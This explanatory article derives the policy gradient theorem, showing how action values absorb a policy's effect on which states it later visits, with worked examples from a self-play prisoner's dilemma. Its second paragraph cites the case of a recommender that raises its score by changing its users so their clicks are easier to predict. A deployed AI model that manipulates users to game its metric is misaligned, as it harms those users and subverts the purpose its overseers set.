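# How the policy gradient theorem handles a policy's effect on future state visitation

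## How can a change of policy change performance?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program called an agent learns by trial and error. It acts in an environment, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its policy, the rule by which it picks actions, to collect more reward. The policy gradient theorem is a formula for the derivative of the agent's long-run reward with respect to the adjustable numbers inside the policy. In *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000) proved the theorem for both of the usual ways of scoring a policy, and a family of learning algorithms is now based on it.

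The derivative is harder to compute than it sounds because an action has two kinds of consequences. It earns some immediate reward, and it changes the state of the environment, which determines what rewards are available next. For example, a content recommender might be scored on how accurately it predicts clicks. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) point out in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* that such a system can raise its score by making better predictions or by changing its users so that their clicks are easier to predict. The derivative of the score has to include the effect of changing the users as well as the effect of predicting better.

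### States, policies and values

The standard mathematical model is the Markov decision process. Time runs in steps. At each step the environment is in some state $s$, a snapshot of everything that bears on what happens next. The agent takes an action $a$, receives a reward, and the environment moves to a new state $s'$. Two functions describe the environment:

- the transition probabilities $P(s'|s,a)$, which give the chance of landing in $s'$ after taking $a$ in $s$;
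- the expected immediate reward $R(s,a)$.

"Markov" means that these two functions depend only on the current state and action. Neither function contains the policy, so the environment responds to an action in the same way whichever policy chose it. A change of policy can therefore affect reward only by changing how often the agent takes each action.

The policy $\pi(a|s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. It has a vector of parameters $\theta$, which might be the weights of a neural network or a single number. A policy gradient method starts from some $\theta$ and repeatedly takes a small step uphill:

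$$\theta \leftarrow \theta + \alpha \nabla J(\theta)$$

Here $J$ is the performance of the policy, $\alpha$ is a step size, and $\nabla$ stands for the derivative with respect to $\theta$.

A random policy helps keep changes in performance gradual. Many older methods estimate how good each action is and always take the one with the highest estimate, so a tiny change in an estimate can make the agent switch actions. Sutton and colleagues note that with a differentiable random policy, small changes in $\theta$ make only small changes in the policy and in how often the agent visits each state. The gradient of performance can therefore guide changes to $\theta$.

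Rewards arrive over many steps, and each step of delay multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number from 0 to 1. At $\gamma = 0.9$, for example, a reward of 1 that lies three steps ahead counts as 0.729. Only the immediate reward counts at $\gamma = 0$, while all rewards count in full at $\gamma = 1$, where the discounted sum can grow without limit unless the run of steps is sure to end. An episode is a run that ends, after which the environment returns to a starting state.

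Two further quantities summarise the future. The state value $V(s)$ is the expected discounted reward from state $s$ onwards, if the agent follows its current policy. The action value $Q(s,a)$ is the same thing except that the first action is fixed at $a$, and the policy takes over afterwards. Each follows from the other:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) \qquad\quad Q(s,a) = R(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

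The second equation splits an action value into what the action earns now and what the resulting state is worth.

### Two ways to score a policy

The first way is to pick a start state $s_0$ and ask for the expected discounted reward from there, so that performance is just $V(s_0)$:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t r_t\right]$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for the action at step $t$. This objective has its own measure of how much each state matters, the visitation distribution. It adds up the probabilities of being in a state at each step, with the same discounting:

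$$d(s) = \sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$$

These weights sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 10 when $\gamma = 0.9$, rather than to 1 as their name suggests. Some authors multiply them by $1-\gamma$ to turn them into probabilities, and *Discounted Policy Gradient and Actor-Critic* (Papini, 2026) gives a way to sample from the result. The method runs the policy and, before each action, stops with probability $1-\gamma$. The chance of stopping in a given state equals that state's normalised weight. States that the agent tends to meet early weigh more, because fewer runs last long enough to reach the later ones.

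The second way to score a policy is by its average reward per step, $J$, over an endless run with no discounting. The long-run share of time that the agent spends in state $s$ is $d(s)$. Sutton and colleagues assume that this share exists and does not depend on where the run began. Because an endless undiscounted sum of rewards generally diverges, $J$ is subtracted from the reward at every step, and $Q(s,a)$ is the expected sum of these differences after the agent takes $a$ in $s$.

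Both objectives take the same form once each has its own $d$:

$$J(\theta) = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,R(s,a)$$

The inner sum is the expected immediate reward in state $s$, and performance is the sum of these rewards over states, each weighted by how much the agent visits the state. For the average-reward objective, this nearly restates the definition. For the discounted objective, it takes a line of algebra, which Papini writes out. The expected reward at step $t$ is the probability of being in each state at that step, times the expected immediate reward there, summed over states. Multiplying this by $\gamma^t$ and adding over all steps gives the discounted performance. When the sum over steps is done before the sum over states, the factors that depend on $t$ add up to $d(s)$.

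So the discounted score has two equivalent expressions, and *Characterizing the Gap Between Actor-Critic and Policy Gradient* (Wen, Kumar and colleagues, 2021) gives both. The first uses the values of the states where a run begins, which include expected future rewards. The second uses only immediate rewards and accounts for time entirely through the visitation weights. This second expression makes it easy to see how a policy affects its own future states.

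### The derivative in two parts

The parameters $\theta$ appear twice in the expression for $J$: once in the action probabilities $\pi(a|s)$, and once, less visibly, in the weights $d(s)$. The product rule of calculus therefore gives two terms:

$$\nabla J = \underbrace{\sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{direct effect}} \;+\; \underbrace{\sum_s \nabla d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,R(s,a)}_{\text{future-state effect}}$$

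The direct effect is the change in reward when the agent chooses differently in the same states. The future-state effect is the change in reward when the agent visits different states but its choices in each state stay the same.

The direct effect is fairly easy to estimate from experience, without a model of the environment. An agent that follows its policy visits states in the right proportions (with discounting where the objective calls for it), observes the rewards, and can compute $\nabla\pi$ from the policy's formula.

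The future-state effect looks much worse. For the discounted objective, the weight on a state comes from starting there or from arriving there out of some other state:

$$d(s') = \mathbf{1}[s' = s_0] + \gamma \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,P(s'|s,a)$$

The first term is 1 for the start state and 0 for every other. Differentiating both sides gives

$$\nabla d(s') = \gamma \sum_s \sum_a \Big[\, d(s)\,\nabla\pi(a|s) + \nabla d(s)\,\pi(a|s) \,\Big] P(s'|s,a)$$

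This equation for $\nabla d$ has two problems. First, every term is multiplied by transition probabilities that the learner doesn't know. It sees only one next state at a time, for the action it took. Second, $\nabla d$ appears on both sides, because changing how often the agent visits one state changes how often it visits later states. Solving for $\nabla d$ therefore means solving a system of linear equations with one unknown per state, once for every policy parameter. This is infeasible in this form for a neural network policy in an environment with too many states to list. *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Lehmann, 2024) similarly notes that it is not obvious at first how expected reward depends on the parameters, since a new policy also shifts the distribution of states.

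One could measure a parameter's effect on performance without the equations by changing it slightly, running the new policy until the frequency of visits to each state stabilizes, and comparing the rewards with those of the old policy. This requires a separate comparison for each parameter, and each comparison needs a lot of data when rewards are noisy.

Another option is to learn the missing derivative, which describes how the long-run state distribution changes with the policy parameters. *Derivatives of Logarithmic Stationary Distributions for Policy Gradient Reinforcement Learning* (Morimura, Uchibe and colleagues, 2010) presents a way to do this for the average-reward objective. With an estimate of that derivative, an algorithm can set the discount factor to zero and still estimate the average-reward gradient, without value functions.

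They also remark that most conventional policy gradient algorithms neglect the term with this derivative, or make no explicit use of it. An algorithm that ignores the policy's effect on future states follows the wrong gradient. But an algorithm can follow the correct gradient without computing $\nabla d$, because the policy gradient theorem gives the whole of $\nabla J$, both effects included, in a formula where $\nabla d$ does not appear.

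### A game against one's own past

The two effects can be computed by hand in a small example from Krueger and colleagues. It is a version of the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. In this version, a single agent plays against itself one step earlier. Krueger and colleagues designed the game to test whether learners that are supposed to optimize only the present reward actually behave that way.

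The state is the agent's previous action, and the reward depends on that action and the current one:

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| **Defected last step** | −1/2 | −1 |
| **Cooperated last step** | 1/2 | 0 |

In either row, the agent gets half a point less if it cooperates now, while in either column it gets a full point more if it cooperated last time. The agent's current action becomes the next state.

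The agent observes nothing, so its policy cannot depend on the state. It cooperates with the same probability $p$ at every step, whatever it did before. In the original set-up, the adjustable parameter is a real number that a sigmoid function converts into the probability of defecting. Working with $p$ directly is easier. By the chain rule, switching to the original parameter multiplies both effects by the same factor, $-p(1-p)$, so their relative sizes don't change.

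Now the average reward per step. The agent cooperates with probability $p$ at each step, so the previous action was cooperation a share $p$ of the time and defection a share $1-p$. Those are the visitation weights. The expected immediate rewards are:

- after cooperating: $\;p \cdot 0 + (1-p)\cdot\tfrac12 = \tfrac{1-p}{2}$
- after defecting: $\;p \cdot (-1) + (1-p)\cdot(-\tfrac12) = -\tfrac{1+p}{2}$

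Weighting each by its share of the time gives

$$J = p\cdot\frac{1-p}{2} - (1-p)\cdot\frac{1+p}{2} = \frac{p-1}{2}$$

An agent that always defects averages a reward of −1/2 per step, and one that always cooperates averages 0. The derivative of average reward with respect to $p$ is +1/2 everywhere, so cooperating more always increases long-run reward.

The two parts of that derivative have opposite signs. For the direct effect, keep the weights fixed and differentiate the expected immediate rewards. Both fall at a rate of 1/2 as $p$ rises, and the weights sum to 1, so the direct effect is −1/2. For the future-state effect, keep the immediate rewards fixed and differentiate the weights. The weight on "cooperated last step" rises at rate 1 and the weight on "defected last step" falls at rate 1, which gives

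$$\frac{1-p}{2} + \frac{1+p}{2} = 1$$

The total is −1/2 + 1 = +1/2, as it should be.

At $p = 0.5$ the agent averages −0.25 per step. If $p$ rose to 0.6 but the agent still met each of the two states half the time, which is impossible, its average would fall to −0.30. Under the new policy the agent has just cooperated 60% of the time, so its average is −0.20. The change in its choices alone lowers the average by 0.05, but the resulting change in how often it meets each state adds 0.10.

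How far the two effects conflict depends on the parameter $\beta$. Each reward in the table is 1 if the agent cooperated last step, plus $\beta$ if it cooperates now, minus 1/2, with $\beta = -1/2$. For a general $\beta$ the average reward is $p + \beta p - 1/2$, so the direct effect is $\beta$ and the future-state effect stays at 1. Krueger and colleagues class the present and future incentives as opposed when $\beta$ is negative and compatible when it is positive. But when $\beta$ is below −1, cooperating loses more reward now than it gains on the next step, so defecting is better in the long run too.

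All of this was easy because we knew the transition rule, which told us that the weight on "cooperated last step" equals $p$. A learner inside the game sees only its own actions and rewards. If it compares the rewards that arrive in the same step as each action, cooperation looks worse by half a point on average, whatever the value of $p$. The data also contain the full point that cooperation earns, but it appears one step later, in the reward for the agent's next action.

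## How does the proof avoid the derivative of the state distribution?

Sutton and colleagues state the theorem once for both objectives, each with its own $d$ and $Q$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

This formula is the same as the one for the direct effect, except that the action value $Q(s,a)$ replaces the immediate reward $R(s,a)$. It no longer contains $\nabla d$, but it still accounts for the future-state effect because $Q$ includes the rewards that follow an action.

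Under the start-state objective, $J$ equals $V(s_0)$, so the proof avoids $\nabla d$ by differentiating $V(s_0)$, which has no visitation weights to differentiate. The product rule produced $\nabla d$ earlier because we applied it to an expression for $J$ that contained $d(s)$. In the proof, the weights appear only in the last step, when we add up how often the agent reaches each state.

### The start-state proof

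Begin with the value of any state $s$, which is the average of its action values:

$$V(s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$$

Both factors depend on $\theta$, so the product rule gives two terms:

$$\nabla V(s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,\nabla Q(s,a)$$

Next, find $\nabla Q$. The action value is $R(s,a) + \gamma\sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)V(s')$. As Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, points out at this step, $R$ and $P$ do not depend on $\theta$. Only the next state's value does, so

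$$\nabla Q(s,a) = \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,\nabla V(s')$$

Two abbreviations keep the rest readable. Let $g(s) = \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a)$. This is how fast the value of $s$ would change if the agent used the new action probabilities for its present choice only and then went back to the old policy. Let $P_\pi(s'|s) = \sum_a \pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$, the chance of moving from $s$ to $s'$ under the policy. Substituting $\nabla Q$ then gives

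$$\nabla V(s) = g(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s'|s)\,\nabla V(s')$$

So changing the parameters affects a state's value through the choice made there, whose effect is $g(s)$, and through all later choices, whose effects are included in $\nabla V(s')$.

The same equation holds at $s'$, so we can substitute it into itself. Starting from $s_0$ and repeating the substitution gives

$$\nabla V(s_0) = g(s_0) + \gamma \sum_s \Pr(s_1 = s)\,g(s) + \gamma^2 \sum_s \Pr(s_2 = s)\,g(s) + \dots$$

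After $n$ substitutions the part still to be expanded is $\gamma^n \sum_s \Pr(s_n = s)\nabla V(s)$. When $\gamma < 1$ and $\nabla V$ is bounded, this shrinks to zero. (With $\gamma = 1$ it shrinks because the episode has almost surely ended by then.) Now collect everything that multiplies $g(s)$ for a given state. The total is $\sum_t \gamma^t \Pr(s_t = s)$, which is the definition of $d(s)$. Hence

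$$\nabla J = \nabla V(s_0) = \sum_s d(s)\,g(s)$$

and writing out $g(s)$ gives the theorem.

The equation for $\nabla V$ has the unknown on both sides, as the equation for $\nabla d$ did. It is more useful because the transition probabilities appear only as weights in an average over next states, and an agent can do that averaging without knowing them, by running its policy and observing which states follow.

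The infinite expansion isn't strictly necessary. Jones (2020), in *A Clearer Proof of the Policy Gradient Theorem*, replaces it with a short matrix argument that treats each pair of a state and an action as a single node. In the notation used here, the same idea is to multiply the equation for $\nabla V(s)$ by $d(s)$ and sum over states. The weights satisfy

$$\gamma\sum_s d(s)P_\pi(s'|s) = d(s') - \mathbf{1}[s'=s_0]$$

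so every $\nabla V$ cancels except the one at $s_0$.

### Checking it on the game

In the game against one's own past, cooperating costs half a point now and adds one point to the next reward, where it counts as $\gamma$. It has no effect on any reward after that. In both states, therefore,

$$Q(s,\text{cooperate}) - Q(s,\text{defect}) = \gamma - \tfrac12$$

As $p$ rises, the probability of cooperating grows at rate 1 and the probability of defecting falls at rate 1, so $g(s)$ equals this gap. The weights $d(s)$ sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$. The theorem gives

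$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = \frac{\gamma - \tfrac12}{1-\gamma}$$

which is $0.4/0.1 = 4$ at $\gamma = 0.9$.

Differentiating the return directly gives the same answer. The expected reward at step 0 is $-\tfrac{p}{2}$ plus a constant that depends on the start state. At every later step it is $(p-1)/2$, the average reward found earlier. The discounts on those later steps add up to $\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and

$$\frac{dJ}{dp} = -\frac12 + \frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\cdot\frac12 = \frac{\gamma-\tfrac12}{1-\gamma}$$

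At $\gamma = 0.9$ the two parts are $-0.5$ and $4.5$.

### The average-reward proof

The expansion fails for the average-reward objective because, without discounting, the remaining term need not shrink. Sutton and colleagues instead use the stationarity of the long-run state distribution, as does *Regret Analysis of Average-Reward Unichain MDPs via an Actor-Critic Approach* (2025).

Action values now count rewards relative to the average, so

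$$Q(s,a) = R(s,a) - J + \sum_{s'} P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The average reward $J$ depends on the parameters, and differentiating as before leaves an extra $-\nabla J$:

$$\nabla V(s) = g(s) - \nabla J + \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s'|s)\,\nabla V(s')$$

This is convenient, because $\nabla J$ is what we want. Solve for it:

$$\nabla J = g(s) + \sum_{s'} P_\pi(s'|s)\,\nabla V(s') - \nabla V(s)$$

The left side is the same for every state, although each term on the right varies. Multiply both sides by $d(s)$, the long-run share of time in $s$, and sum over states. The shares add up to 1, so the left side is still $\nabla J$:

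$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\,g(s) + \sum_{s'}\Big[\sum_s d(s)P_\pi(s'|s)\Big]\nabla V(s') - \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla V(s)$$

The term in square brackets is the share of time the agent spends in $s'$ one step later. The long-run distribution is stationary, meaning that one more step of the policy leaves it unchanged, so this term equals $d(s')$. The last two sums then cancel, which leaves $\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)g(s)$.

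In the game, the gap between the action values is $1 - \tfrac12 = \tfrac12$ without discounting, and the shares sum to 1. The derivative is therefore $+\tfrac12$, which matches the earlier result from the product rule.

### A proof that keeps the derivative in view

Neither proof so far includes $\nabla d$ explicitly, which can make its absence from the result look suspicious. Papini's proof of the discounted theorem does include it.

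His proof uses the advantage of an action, $A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is how much better it is to take $a$ once than to follow the policy. Take two policies, with parameters $\theta$ and $\theta'$. Their difference in performance is the sum of the advantages that the policy $\theta$ collects along its own path, when the values of the policy $\theta'$ define those advantages:

$$J(\theta) - J(\theta') = \sum_s d_\theta(s) \sum_a \pi_\theta(a|s)\,A_{\theta'}(s,a)$$

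Differentiate with respect to $\theta$ while holding $\theta'$ fixed, and then set $\theta' = \theta$:

$$\nabla J = \sum_s \nabla d(s) \sum_a \pi(a|s)\,A(s,a) + \sum_s d(s) \sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,A(s,a)$$

The sum containing $\nabla d$ is zero because it multiplies $\nabla d$ by the policy's average advantage over its own actions, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)Q(s,a) - V(s)$, which is zero in every state. The other sum is the theorem with $A$ in place of $Q$, which doesn't change the result, for a reason given under baselines below. The lecture notes *Policy gradients* prove the theorem from the same identity.

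### What each assumption does

**Rewards and transitions do not depend on the parameters.** The proof uses this when it differentiates $Q$. Suppose instead that the reward for a given action in a given state changes with $\theta$. Then $\nabla Q$ has an additional $\nabla R(s,a)$, which passes through the rest of the proof alongside $g(s)$, and the result is

$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \Big[\nabla\pi(a|s)\,Q(s,a) + \pi(a|s)\,\nabla R(s,a)\Big]$$

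For example, suppose every reward in the game includes a bonus of $p$, the agent's probability of cooperating, whichever action it takes. The bonus is the same for both actions, so the gap between their values stays at $\gamma - \tfrac12$ and the original formula still gives 4 at $\gamma = 0.9$. But the bonus adds $p/(1-\gamma) = 10p$ to performance, so the true derivative is 14. The extra term accounts for the other 10.

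If the transition probabilities changed with $\theta$, the gradient would also include a similar term, $\gamma\sum_s d(s)\sum_a\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}\nabla P(s'|s,a)V(s')$. An agent would struggle to estimate this term without a model of the environment.

A policy that picks one definite action in each state runs into this problem even in an ordinary environment. *A nearly Blackwell-optimal policy gradient method* (2021) explains the difference. With a random policy, the parameters change the probabilities of the actions, while the consequences of each action stay put. When the policy computes a single action from $\theta$, such as a steering angle, a change in $\theta$ changes the action itself and with it the reward and the transition probabilities. Such policies need a different formula. If the policy is $a = \mu(s)$ and $Q$ is differentiable in the action, Papini shows that

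$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\,\nabla\mu(s)\,\frac{\partial Q(s,a)}{\partial a}\bigg|_{a=\mu(s)}$$

There is no $\nabla d$ here either. A deterministic policy always takes the action $\mu(s)$, whose advantage is zero, so the same cancellation happens.

**The policy is differentiable.** Otherwise $\nabla\pi$ does not exist. A policy that always takes the highest-valued action is not differentiable at ties. According to *Policy gradients*, if there are finitely many states and actions, every $\pi(a|s)$ only needs to have continuous partial derivatives. Infinite state or action spaces need further conditions to allow exchanging derivatives with sums or integrals. Lehmann extends the proof to continuous states and actions.

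The start-state proof requires the action values of the current policy, because $V(s)$ must be the average of $Q(s,a)$ under the same $\pi$ that the proof differentiates. In Papini's version, if $Q$ and $V$ come from another policy, the average advantage $\sum_a \pi(a|s)A(s,a)$ is generally not zero, and the term containing $\nabla d$ no longer disappears. The values must therefore change as learning changes the policy. The formula also requires the current policy's $d$, so states gathered by another policy will generally give a different sum.

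### Estimating the gradient from samples

Running the policy takes care of the weights $d(s)$, apart from the discounting. The sum over actions needs one more step, because $\nabla\pi(a|s)$ is not a probability and the agent cannot sample from it. Multiply and divide by $\pi(a|s)$:

$$\nabla\pi(a|s) = \pi(a|s)\,\frac{\nabla\pi(a|s)}{\pi(a|s)} = \pi(a|s)\,\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$$

The derivative of the log-probability, $\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$, is the score. Dividing by $\pi(a|s)$ compensates for the fact that the agent takes its preferred actions more often and so sees more of their results. The start-state gradient becomes an expectation over runs of the policy:

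$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\, \nabla\log\pi(a_t|s_t)\,Q(s_t,a_t)\right]$$

For the average-reward objective, it is the long-run average of score times action value, with no $\gamma^t$.

$Q$ is unknown, but the agent can replace it with the discounted reward it receives from step $t$ onwards, $G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$. The expected value of $G_t$, given the state and action at step $t$, is $Q(s_t,a_t)$, so the estimate is still right on average. The agent can instead use a critic, a learned estimate of the values, which usually makes the updates less noisy but can introduce a systematic error.

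The factor $\gamma^t$ is easy to lose. Rawat writes the update without it and calls the result an unbiased estimate of the gradient, which for $\gamma < 1$ is not true in general. *Classical Policy Gradient* (2019) argues that an update without the factor does not properly account for how the policy changes the state distribution. One can see why in an endless run. Let $\mu(s)$ be the long-run share of time in $s$. Without $\gamma^t$, late states count as much as early ones, and the average update per step is $\sum_s \mu(s)g(s)$. Replacing $g(s)$ by $\nabla V(s) - \gamma\sum_{s'}P_\pi(s'|s)\nabla V(s')$ and using the stationarity of $\mu$ gives

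$$\sum_s \mu(s)\,g(s) = (1-\gamma)\sum_s \mu(s)\,\nabla V(s)$$

The right side measures how the discounted value of each state changes while the shares $\mu(s)$ are held fixed. In the game, holding them fixed doesn't distort the direction of the update, because the gap between cooperating and defecting is the same in both states. It can distort the direction when the best parameter change differs between early and late states.

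Papini builds an estimator on the random stopping rule that samples states by their discounted weights. The method runs the policy until the rule stops it, records the score of the next action, and then adds up undiscounted rewards from that action on, with a chance $1-\gamma$ of stopping after each one. The score times this sum, divided by $1-\gamma$, gives the correct gradient on average. Papini calls the method impractical, partly because it discards all rewards before the recorded action and partly because the estimates are so noisy.

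### Why a baseline changes nothing on average

Much of the noise has nothing to do with which action is better. If every action in a state leads to a return of around 100, then every sample contains the score times roughly 100, and the small differences between actions are hard to make out. The remedy is to subtract a baseline $b(s)$ from the action value. It can be any number that depends on the state and not on the action taken there. Its total contribution in a given state is

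$$\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,b(s) = b(s)\,\nabla\sum_a\pi(a|s) = b(s)\,\nabla 1 = 0$$

The probabilities always sum to 1, so any increase in one comes with an equal total decrease in the others. If $b$ varied with the action, we could not factor it out of the sum, and the argument would fail.

Taking $b(s) = V(s)$ turns the action value into the advantage, which is why Papini's formula with $A$ agrees with the original. In the game at $p = 0.5$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the state that follows cooperation has a value of −2. The samples from that state are:

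| Action now | Score | $Q$ | Score × $Q$ | Score × $(Q-V)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2 | −1.8 | −3.6 | 0.4 |
| **Defect** | −2 | −2.2 | 4.4 | 0.4 |

Each action is equally likely, so both of the last two columns average 0.4, which is $\gamma - \tfrac12$. But without the baseline, a single sample can easily have the wrong sign, while with it every sample is exactly right. (The game is unusually kind here. A real learner would also have noise in its estimates of $Q$ and $V$.)

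The same identity applies to one common reward that depends on the parameters. Some algorithms add a bonus proportional to $-\log\pi(a|s)$ to keep the policy random. Differentiating this bonus adds a term to the gradient proportional to $\sum_a \pi(a|s)\nabla\log\pi(a|s)$, which is $\sum_a\nabla\pi(a|s) = 0$. $Q$ must still include the bonus, but the gradient needs no correction.

### Where the theorem came from

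The sampled form is older than the theorem. *Simple Statistical Gradient-Following Algorithms for Connectionist Reinforcement Learning* (Williams, 1992) collected results that Williams had partly published in reports from 1986 to 1988. He studied neural networks with random outputs, mostly on tasks where each reward depends only on the latest input and output. His REINFORCE algorithms change each weight in proportion to the reward, minus a baseline, times the score. Williams proved that the average change is in a direction that increases expected reward whatever the baseline, so he couldn't use this theory to identify the best baseline. He concluded from experiments that the choice matters a great deal. For example, a single unit with two actions can settle on the worse action if rewards are always positive and there is no baseline. With a baseline between the two rewards, every update favours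 the better action.

Williams also extended REINFORCE to episodes with a single reward at the end, and his proof handles the state distribution in another way. He imagined a separate copy of the network, with its own weights, for each time step. The weights in the copy for step $t$ cannot affect the input at step $t$, because that input arrives before the copy does anything, so the derivative of the input distribution with respect to those weights is zero. They can affect the output at step $t$ and everything after it, and the final reward reflects all of that. The copies of each weight are really the same weight, so by the chain rule its derivative is the sum of the derivatives with respect to the copies.

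The resulting update multiplies the sum of the scores by the reward for the whole episode. Williams reported that it was especially slow, since it spreads credit evenly over all past steps. When rewards arrive throughout the episode, an action's credit can leave out the rewards that came before it, because they are already fixed when the agent acts and so behave like a baseline. The sum of the remaining rewards is an estimate of $Q$, and Sutton and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem can be seen as a consequence of Williams's theory.

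For average reward, they trace the formula to Marbach and Tsitsiklis (1998), who first discussed the version with action values in *Simulation-Based Optimization of Markov Reward Processes*. A related expression that uses state values appears in two earlier papers: *Reinforcement Learning Algorithm for Partially Observable Markov Decision Problems* by Jaakkola, Singh and Jordan (1995), on learners that cannot see the full state, and a 1997 paper by Cao and Chen on the sensitivity of Markov processes.

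Sutton and colleagues claimed to add the start-state case and simpler, more direct proofs. Their main new result concerned learned critics, which replace $Q$ with an approximation $f_w(s,a)$, where $w$ is the critic's own parameter vector. This replacement normally distorts the gradient, but they proved that it does not if the derivative of $f_w$ with respect to $w$ equals the policy's score and $w$ has converged to a value that minimises the squared error in $Q$, weighted by how often the policy visits each state and takes each action. The remaining error is then uncorrelated with the score, so it contributes nothing to the gradient. Konda and Tsitsiklis independently reached a very similar result.

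The 2000 paper used this to derive what it presented as the first proof that a form of policy iteration with general differentiable function approximators converges to a locally optimal policy. The method alternates between fitting a critic and improving the policy. The proof assumes bounded rewards, a policy with bounded second derivatives, step sizes that shrink at a suitable rate, and a critic that meets both conditions in every round.

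## Where does the effect on future states go?

The policy gradient theorem omits the derivative of the visitation distribution, $\nabla d$, even though it isn't zero. In the game against one's own past, the agent reaches the state "cooperated last step" by cooperating, so the discounted weight on that state is $\gamma p/(1-\gamma)$, plus 1 if the run starts there. At $\gamma = 0.9$, the derivative of this weight with respect to $p$ is 9, and the derivative of the weight on "defected last step" is $-9$. The theorem still gives the correct derivative, 4, because the action values account for this shift in visits. Some matrix algebra shows which part of the action values contains it.

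### Differentiating the visitation weights

Suppose there are finitely many states. Let $d$ and $\rho$ be row vectors with one entry per state, where $\rho$ holds the probability of starting in each. Let $P_\pi$ be the matrix of transition probabilities under the policy, and let $r_\pi$ be the column vector of expected immediate rewards, $\sum_a \pi(a|s)R(s,a)$. In this notation, the earlier equation for the weights becomes

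$$d = \rho + \gamma\, d P_\pi \qquad\text{and therefore}\qquad d = \rho\,(I - \gamma P_\pi)^{-1}$$

where $I$ is the identity matrix. The inverse equals the infinite sum $I + \gamma P_\pi + \gamma^2 P_\pi^2 + \dots$, and its entry in row $s$ and column $s'$ is the expected discounted number of visits to $s'$ in a run that starts in $s$. Call this matrix $M$. It also converts rewards into state values, $V = M r_\pi$, because the value of a state is the sum of the immediate rewards in all the states that a run from there will visit, weighted by those visits.

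To differentiate $M$, start from $M(I - \gamma P_\pi) = I$, which holds whatever the parameters are. The right side is constant, so the product rule gives

$$\nabla M\,(I - \gamma P_\pi) - \gamma M\,\nabla P_\pi = 0$$

Multiplying on the right by $M$ and rearranging gives $\nabla M = \gamma M\,\nabla P_\pi\,M$. The start distribution does not depend on the policy, so multiplying on the left by $\rho$ gives $\nabla d = \gamma\, d\,\nabla P_\pi\, M$. Now multiply on the right by the rewards:

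$$\nabla d\; r_\pi = \gamma\, d\,\nabla P_\pi\, V$$

The left side is the future-state effect as the product rule first defined it, the change in visits times the immediate rewards. The right side has the same value but doesn't contain $\nabla d$. In it, $d$ weights each state, $\nabla P_\pi$ is how the change in policy there changes the probabilities of the next states, and $V$ is the expected return from those next states. The factor $\gamma$ discounts that return because the next states are one step ahead.

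Both sides are the same product, $\gamma\,\rho M\,\nabla P_\pi\,M r_\pi$, and differ only in which multiplications come first. Working from the left produces $\nabla d$, which requires solving the linear equations separately for each policy parameter. Working from the right produces $V$, which is the same for all of them. *Gradient-based Reinforcement Planning in Policy-Search Methods* (Kwee, Hutter and Schmidhuber, 2001) uses this approach, known as the adjoint method, to plan in an environment whose transition probabilities the agent knows. It requires two solutions, one for visits and one for values, whereas changing the entries of the transition matrix one at a time and measuring the results would require about $1 + n^2$ solutions for $n$ states.

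The rewards depend on the state but not the action, so the direct effect is zero and the future-state effect is the entire gradient. This gradient was enough to solve a 10-by-10 maze. The stochastic policy improved slowly, but an agent that always took the policy's most probable action found the shortest path, which is 14 steps, within a few iterations.

### The two halves of an action value

Writing out the action value as immediate reward plus discounted next-state value splits the theorem in two:

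$$\nabla J = \sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\,R(s,a) \;+\; \gamma\sum_s d(s)\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)\sum_{s'}P(s'|s,a)\,V(s')$$

The first sum is the direct effect. The environment's transition probabilities do not depend on the policy parameters, so $\sum_a \nabla\pi(a|s)P(s'|s,a)$ equals $\nabla P_\pi(s'|s)$. The second sum is therefore $\gamma\, d\,\nabla P_\pi\, V$, which the matrix identity shows to be the future-state effect. This equality holds exactly for each policy parameter.

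In the game at $\gamma = 0.9$, the weights sum to 10. As $p$ rises, the expected immediate reward in each state falls at a rate of 1/2, so the direct effect is −5. The weight on "cooperated last step" rises at a rate of 9, and the weight on the other state falls at the same rate. The expected immediate reward is 1 higher in "cooperated last step", so the future-state effect is 9. The right side of the identity is also $0.9 \times 10 \times 1 = 9$, because the previous action affects only the current reward and the two states therefore differ by 1 in value too. The total effect is −5 + 9 = 4.

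The two sides have the same total but divide it differently among the states. Take $p = 0.5$ and a run that starts in "cooperated last step", so that the weights are 5.5 and 4.5:

| State | Change in visits × immediate reward | $\gamma$ × visits × change in next state's value |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperated last step** | 9 × 0.25 = 2.25 | 0.9 × 5.5 × 1 = 4.95 |
| **Defected last step** | −9 × −0.75 = 6.75 | 0.9 × 4.5 × 1 = 4.05 |
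| **Total** | 9 | 9 |

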